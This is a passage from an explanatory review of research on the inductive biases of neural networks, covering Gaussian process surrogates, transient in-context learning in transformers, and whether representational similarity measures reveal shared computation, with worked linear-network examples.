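Other kinds of meta-learning avoid this difficulty. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes recurrent networks whose parameters store what many tasks have in common, while their changing activity tracks the current task. With enough training, this activity comes close to ideal Bayesian updating. The article also describes a proposal that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, helps animals learn the structure behind rewards as well as signaling unexpected ones. This proposal at least suggests where in the brain to look for a similar process.

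### Reading a prior from a network's predictions

Researchers can also work in the other direction, starting with a network and looking for a prior that describes it. Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, did this with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. For any finite set of inputs, a Gaussian process gives the outputs a joint bell-curve distribution. Its main ingredient is a kernel, a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. A common kernel is

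k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here ℓ is the lengthscale. When ℓ = 1, the correlation between outputs is 0.61 for inputs one unit apart but only 0.01 for inputs three units apart. A longer lengthscale therefore favors smoother functions over rapidly changing ones. Li and colleagues used more flexible kernels, including one that can represent repeating patterns.

They followed Grant's proposal to study whole families of networks, collecting the predictions of many networks of one design and choosing the kernel settings that made those predictions most probable. Because they fitted the kernel to the networks' answers, right or wrong, it describes how the networks extrapolate.

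Li and colleagues first checked the method on effects that other researchers had already found. Networks tend to learn slow variation before fast variation. When Li and colleagues trained networks on sums of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, the fitted kernel contained only low frequencies early in training, and higher ones appeared later. The second effect occurs in very deep networks before any training. As layers are added, the output begins to change so quickly that neighboring inputs get almost unrelated outputs. The fitted kernels showed this at 256 layers for networks built from rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), and at 512 layers for networks built from sine functions.

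The researchers then tried to predict how well networks would generalize. They fitted one kernel to the training data and another to the networks' predictions for held-out inputs, with a separate lengthscale for each input feature. If the two sets of lengthscales disagree, the networks rely too much on some features that matter little in the data, or too little on some that matter more. Closer agreement should therefore go with a smaller gap between test error and training error. Across 32 combinations of design and training settings, this held on five of seven datasets.

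This result is useful because it connects an inferred bias to errors that matter in practice. The approach also takes a lot of computation, because the researchers trained 50 networks for each combination and Gaussian processes need much more computation as the data grow. It is not yet known whether the approach could describe a large language model.

### Whether capable networks make Bayesian models unnecessary

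Neural networks now do many things that once seemed to require carefully designed priors, so it is reasonable to ask whether psychology still needs Bayesian models. In *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, Griffiths, Grant and their coauthors reply that researchers can use the two kinds of model to answer different questions. They draw on the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A Bayesian model describes the problem and its ideal solution, while a neural network is a hypothesis about the procedure or the parts. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics.

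This reply works only if networks can behave as if they had the priors in Bayesian models. The article cites the 2018 result and McCoy and Griffiths's language network as evidence that they can. Later findings on the language network make this part of the argument weaker than it seemed in 2024.

The researchers also used a Bayesian model to describe an AI system. They asked GPT-4 to estimate totals from partial information, such as how long a person of a given age will live. Psychologists had asked people the same kind of question in 2006. The researchers then inferred the prior that would explain GPT-4's answers. For life spans, it was a bell curve centered at 78.9 years. They call these results preliminary, but the method describes a system's expectations compactly and lets researchers compare them directly with people's.

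However, a Bayesian description can become too easy to defend. The article suggests that systematic departures from the Bayesian ideal might reflect approximate inference with limited resources. If the theory can fit both behavior that matches the ideal and behavior that departs from it, neither is strong evidence for the theory. The theory is easier to test when researchers state the prior first and then predict particular mistakes, as in the letter-counting experiment with GPT-4.

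## Evidence from training over time and from internal representations

Most of the tests and models described so far examine a network after training. Grant and her coauthors have also followed networks during training and studied their internal activity, which can reveal changes and differences that don't show in the networks' answers. This raises a new difficulty, because two networks can solve a task equally well with very different patterns of internal activity.

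### An ability that appears and then fades

A large language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its input, such as English words followed by their French translations, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. When a model instead answers from what training has stored in its parameters, they call it in-weights learning. Meta-learning aims at an ability similar to in-context learning, but GPT-3 developed in-context learning without anyone training for it.

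In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan, Grant and colleagues asked whether in-context learning lasts. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on a task that could be solved in two ways. Each input contained eight pictures of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth picture for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels of all 1,600 characters.

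The researchers tested the two strategies separately. To test in-context learning, they randomly labeled two characters 0 and 1, which made memorized labels useless. Guessing would be right half the time. To test in-weights learning, they gave the network eight pictures that didn't match the ninth, so only memorized labels could help.

Accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and then declined. Accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased, and the training loss, the error that training reduces, kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings did not show the decline because they stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

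Making the networks deeper did not prevent the decline. When the researchers replaced the pictures with word encodings from Meta's LLaMA language models, in-context learning also declined in every case where it had emerged. Wider networks and more characters made the decline more gradual. A moderately skewed mixture, with a few common characters and many rare ones, delayed the decline, but in-context learning never appeared when the skew was extreme.

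The most effective remedy was L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large parameters:

total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ wᵢ²

As the researchers raised λ, the decline became less steep and then seemed to stop, at least for the training lengths they tried. The decline returned when λ was above 0.0001. This suggests that in-context learning needs smaller parameters than memorizing the labels does. But the networks that kept in-context learning did little or no in-weights learning, while large language models clearly do both.

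In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, a follow-up without Grant, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used a two-layer transformer to study why in-context learning disappears. They found that the strategy that replaced it was a hybrid. The network recalled the correct label from training, but could give it only if that label appeared somewhere in the input. It was still right 98.7 percent of the time when the label appeared beside the wrong picture, but barely above chance when the label was missing.

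Both strategies use the network's second layer to find a label in the input and copy it to the output. They differ in the first layer, which links each label to the picture before it for in-context learning but processes each label on its own for the hybrid strategy. The second layer hardly changes when one strategy replaces the other. When the researchers gave networks from earlier in training the second layer from the end of training, the networks' behavior changed little.

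The shared layer helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a network starting from scratch learned very slowly, but one that started with the second layer of a fully trained hybrid network learned quickly. The hybrid strategy helps in-context learning emerge, then later competes with it for the first layer. Singh and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning would last if finding a match were easier, so they made the matching picture identical to the one the network had to label. In-context learning then persisted as predicted, in both the small network and a 12-layer one, which is good evidence for their explanation.

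These results show that testing one checkpoint, a saved copy of a network from one point in training, can't establish that later checkpoints will keep the same ability. The training loss can keep falling while the ability fades, so developers can't detect the change from the loss alone. Developers often train small models for longer than usual to make them more capable, so they would need to keep testing in-context learning as training continues. A comparison with people also applies only to the checkpoint that researchers tested.

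Neither study trained a large language model. Natural language has a huge vocabulary and a skewed mixture of common and rare words, and both properties delayed the decline in the 2023 experiments. The studies give developers a reason to check for the effect in large models, but they don't show that it occurs there.

### How data shape what a neuron responds to

Training also determines which parts of the input a single unit responds to. Many neurons in the early visual system respond only to a small patch of the visual field, called a localized receptive field. A common explanation is that the brain needs to encode images efficiently, with few neurons active at once. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, showed that localized fields can also emerge in an artificial network with no explicit pressure for efficiency. They derived equations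 for one neuron learning to tell apart two kinds of artificial signal. The result depended on the excess kurtosis of the values at each position in the signal:

excess kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and reaches its minimum, −2, when every value is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The neuron developed a localized field when excess kurtosis was negative enough. When it was positive enough, the neuron's weights formed waves across the whole input. For signals made of +1s and −1s, the equations predicted the exact center of the field in 26 of 28 runs with different starting weights. However, the signals were much simpler than natural images, and the neurons did not become sensitive to the orientation of edges, unlike many neurons in the visual cortex.

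### Comparing patterns inside two systems

Researchers can also use representational comparison, which measures how similarly two systems represent the same inputs. In representational similarity analysis, a researcher shows both systems the same pictures and calculates, within each system, how similar the patterns of activity are for every pair of pictures. The researcher then correlates the two sets of similarities. The method doesn't require matching individual neurons, so neuroscientists have used it to compare electrode recordings from monkeys with brain scans of people. Another common method, linear predictivity, uses linear regression to predict one system's activity from the other's.

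*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review with Grant among its many authors, offers a common framework for such studies. Researchers choose the inputs, the two systems, a way to measure activity, a way to transform the measurements if necessary, and a formula for the final score. They may want to measure similarity, map both systems into a shared space, or make one system more like the other.

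The choice of images can affect the result. Shape and texture usually go together in ordinary photographs, so two systems may look alike even if they rely on different cues. The choice of formula can also affect it. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine a system that uses 99 percent of its neurons for signal A and 1 percent for signal B, and another that does the opposite. The two would look identical under linear regression, because both contain both signals, but very different under similarity analysis, because different signals dominate their activity.

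Grant (2024) argued in an October talk, *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, that the choice of comparison method can even reverse a study's conclusion. An August poster by Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) has the same title. Different methods can disagree even in an idealized test where researchers know the correct model. Grant proposed choosing the method to suit the hypothesis. For example, a study that matches individual neurons may need a different measure from one that tests whether a model predicts responses to new kinds of stimuli.

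### The same answers from different patterns

Even when a suitable method finds that two systems have similar representations, the systems may not do the same thing. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied this mathematically in *Not all solutions are created equal*, using two-layer linear networks. These networks multiply the input by one set of weights to produce a hidden pattern, then multiply that pattern by another set to produce the output. They are much simpler than practical networks, but researchers can describe every possible solution to a task exactly.

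Suppose a network must answer 1 to both of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Here are two solutions:

| Network | Hidden pattern for (1, 0) | Hidden pattern for (0, 1) | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

To get the output, multiply each number in the hidden pattern by its output weight and add the results. Both networks answer 1 to both inputs, and because they are linear, they also agree on every other input. A standard measure of how similar two patterns are is the cosine of the angle between them:

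cosine similarity = (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

The similarity is 0 in network A and 1/√2, or about 0.71, in network B. Network B's second hidden unit has an output weight of zero, so its activity has no effect on the output. If that unit's value for the second input were 3 instead of 1, the similarity would fall to 0.32 and the output would stay the same.

Two networks can also have the same representations but compute different functions. If network A's output weights change to (1, −1), its hidden patterns stay the same, but its output for the second input becomes −1.

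Braun and colleagues described four classes of solution that all reach the lowest possible training error. Three of them also minimize something else. In the table, "size" means a sum of squares.

| Class of solution | What else it minimizes | Do the training data fix the similarities between hidden patterns? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall input-output function | No |
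| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden patterns plus size of the output weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of all the weights | Yes |

General linear and least-squares solutions allow almost any hidden patterns. In one example, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy, and the researchers chose a solution whose hidden patterns formed the outline of an elephant. The hidden patterns in minimum representation-norm and minimum weight-norm solutions can still be rotated or reflected, but this doesn't change how similar the patterns are to each other. The researchers call representations "task-specific" if the training data fix these similarities and "task-agnostic" otherwise.

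Networks A and B are both task-agnostic. Each network's squared weights add up to 4, while the minimum for this task is 2√2, or about 2.83. A network that reaches the minimum gives both inputs the same hidden pattern, with a cosine similarity of 1. This makes sense because the task never requires telling the inputs apart.

The researchers then changed the weights of networks gradually and at random while keeping their outputs the same. For task-agnostic networks, scores from similarity analysis fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Linear predictivity depended more on the class of solution than on the function. A high score is therefore not reliable evidence of a shared computation. The result also suggests a harmless explanation for why neural activity in animals can drift while their behavior stays stable.

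### When a comparison becomes meaningful

Real networks often do develop representations that reflect their task, so Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that might explain this. Better performance on new data doesn't require task-specific representations, since that depends only on the overall function. Neither does resistance to noise in the input. If W₁ is the matrix of input weights, W₂ the matrix of output weights and X the set of training inputs, the expected extra error has these forms:

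from noise in the input: proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖²

from noise in the weights: proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant

The formula for input noise contains only the overall function, W₂W₁, which is the same for networks A and B. The formula for weight noise includes the hidden patterns, W₁X, and only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize it. The researchers scaled the noise in each layer to simplify this formula. Apart from the constant, the value of the weight-noise formula is 4 for both A and B and 2.83 for the most efficient network.

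Similarity analysis is therefore a reliable guide to function when both systems have a constraint that favors efficient solutions, such as a need to tolerate noisy weights or a penalty on large ones. The constraint must be the same in both, because minimum representation-norm and minimum weight-norm solutions can have different similarities even when they compute the same function, unless the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

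The researchers also trained nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. Training from small starting weights produced task-specific representations. They then altered one network so that its hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its label for any training image. In other tests, they changed the hidden layer but not the outputs, for instance by duplicating units or adding units that had no effect on the answer. Noise in the weights increased the errors of these altered networks faster than those of the originals, as the linear theory predicts. These experiments support the theory beyond linear networks, but they don't cover every possible solution, and nobody can yet describe the full set of solutions for nonlinear networks.

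### Whether demanding tasks make representations converge

Some researchers also expect representations to converge because the more a system has to do, the fewer internal arrangements should be able to do all of it. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued for a version of this view in 2024. The same year, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues proposed that different networks are "converging toward the same way of representing the world", as Sikarwar and Buvanesh put it in their slides on the proposal, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. If this is right, training a network on hard enough tasks could make it a good model of the brain.

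Grant, Braun and colleagues (2026) challenge this view in *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable?*, an abstract and outline for an August keynote and tutorial. They argue that a nonlinear network's freedom to vary its representations doesn't depend on how demanding its task is. A unit with no effect on the output can respond in any way, however hard the task is.

Even if a linear network's task requires every hidden unit, multiplying all its hidden patterns by an invertible matrix, and its output weights by the inverse, leaves its outputs unchanged. Linear regression would perfectly predict the original network's hidden activity from the transformed network's, and vice versa, but the two could still differ under similarity analysis. A demanding task can therefore make networks converge by one measure and not by another. Huh's team used a measure based only on which inputs are closest to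 each other, so Grant's 2024 point about choosing a method also applies here.

Defenders of convergence can reasonably reply that training may not find the unusual solutions, even though they exist. Braun and colleagues needed a special procedure to produce the elephants, while ordinary training gave the same network task-specific representations. They also note that their results fit the theory that gradient descent, the standard method of training by small corrections, already favors efficient solutions. If it does, similarity scores may often be meaningful for networks trained in the usual way.

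But the similarity would then come partly from the training method, and researchers would need separate evidence that brains have a comparable constraint. Connections between neurons fluctuate in strength, so brains plausibly need to tolerate noisy weights. Ordinary training also doesn't always favor small weights. In the 2023 experiments on in-context learning, networks trained without a penalty on large weights moved away from what seems to have been the solution with smaller weights.

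Grant and colleagues suggest studying the different representations that can support the same behavior, because these representations may affect what a system learns next. In the tutorial outline, they propose withholding part of the training data and observing how networks behave. Networks A and B can illustrate why this might work. Suppose a researcher keeps their hidden patterns fixed and trains new output weights, starting from zero, to produce 5 for the input (1, 0). Both networks have the hidden pattern (1, 0) for this input, so both learn the output weights (5, 0). For the withheld input (0, 1), network A then produces 0 and network B produces 5. The networks gave identical outputs on the original task, but their different representations made them extrapolate differently on the new one.
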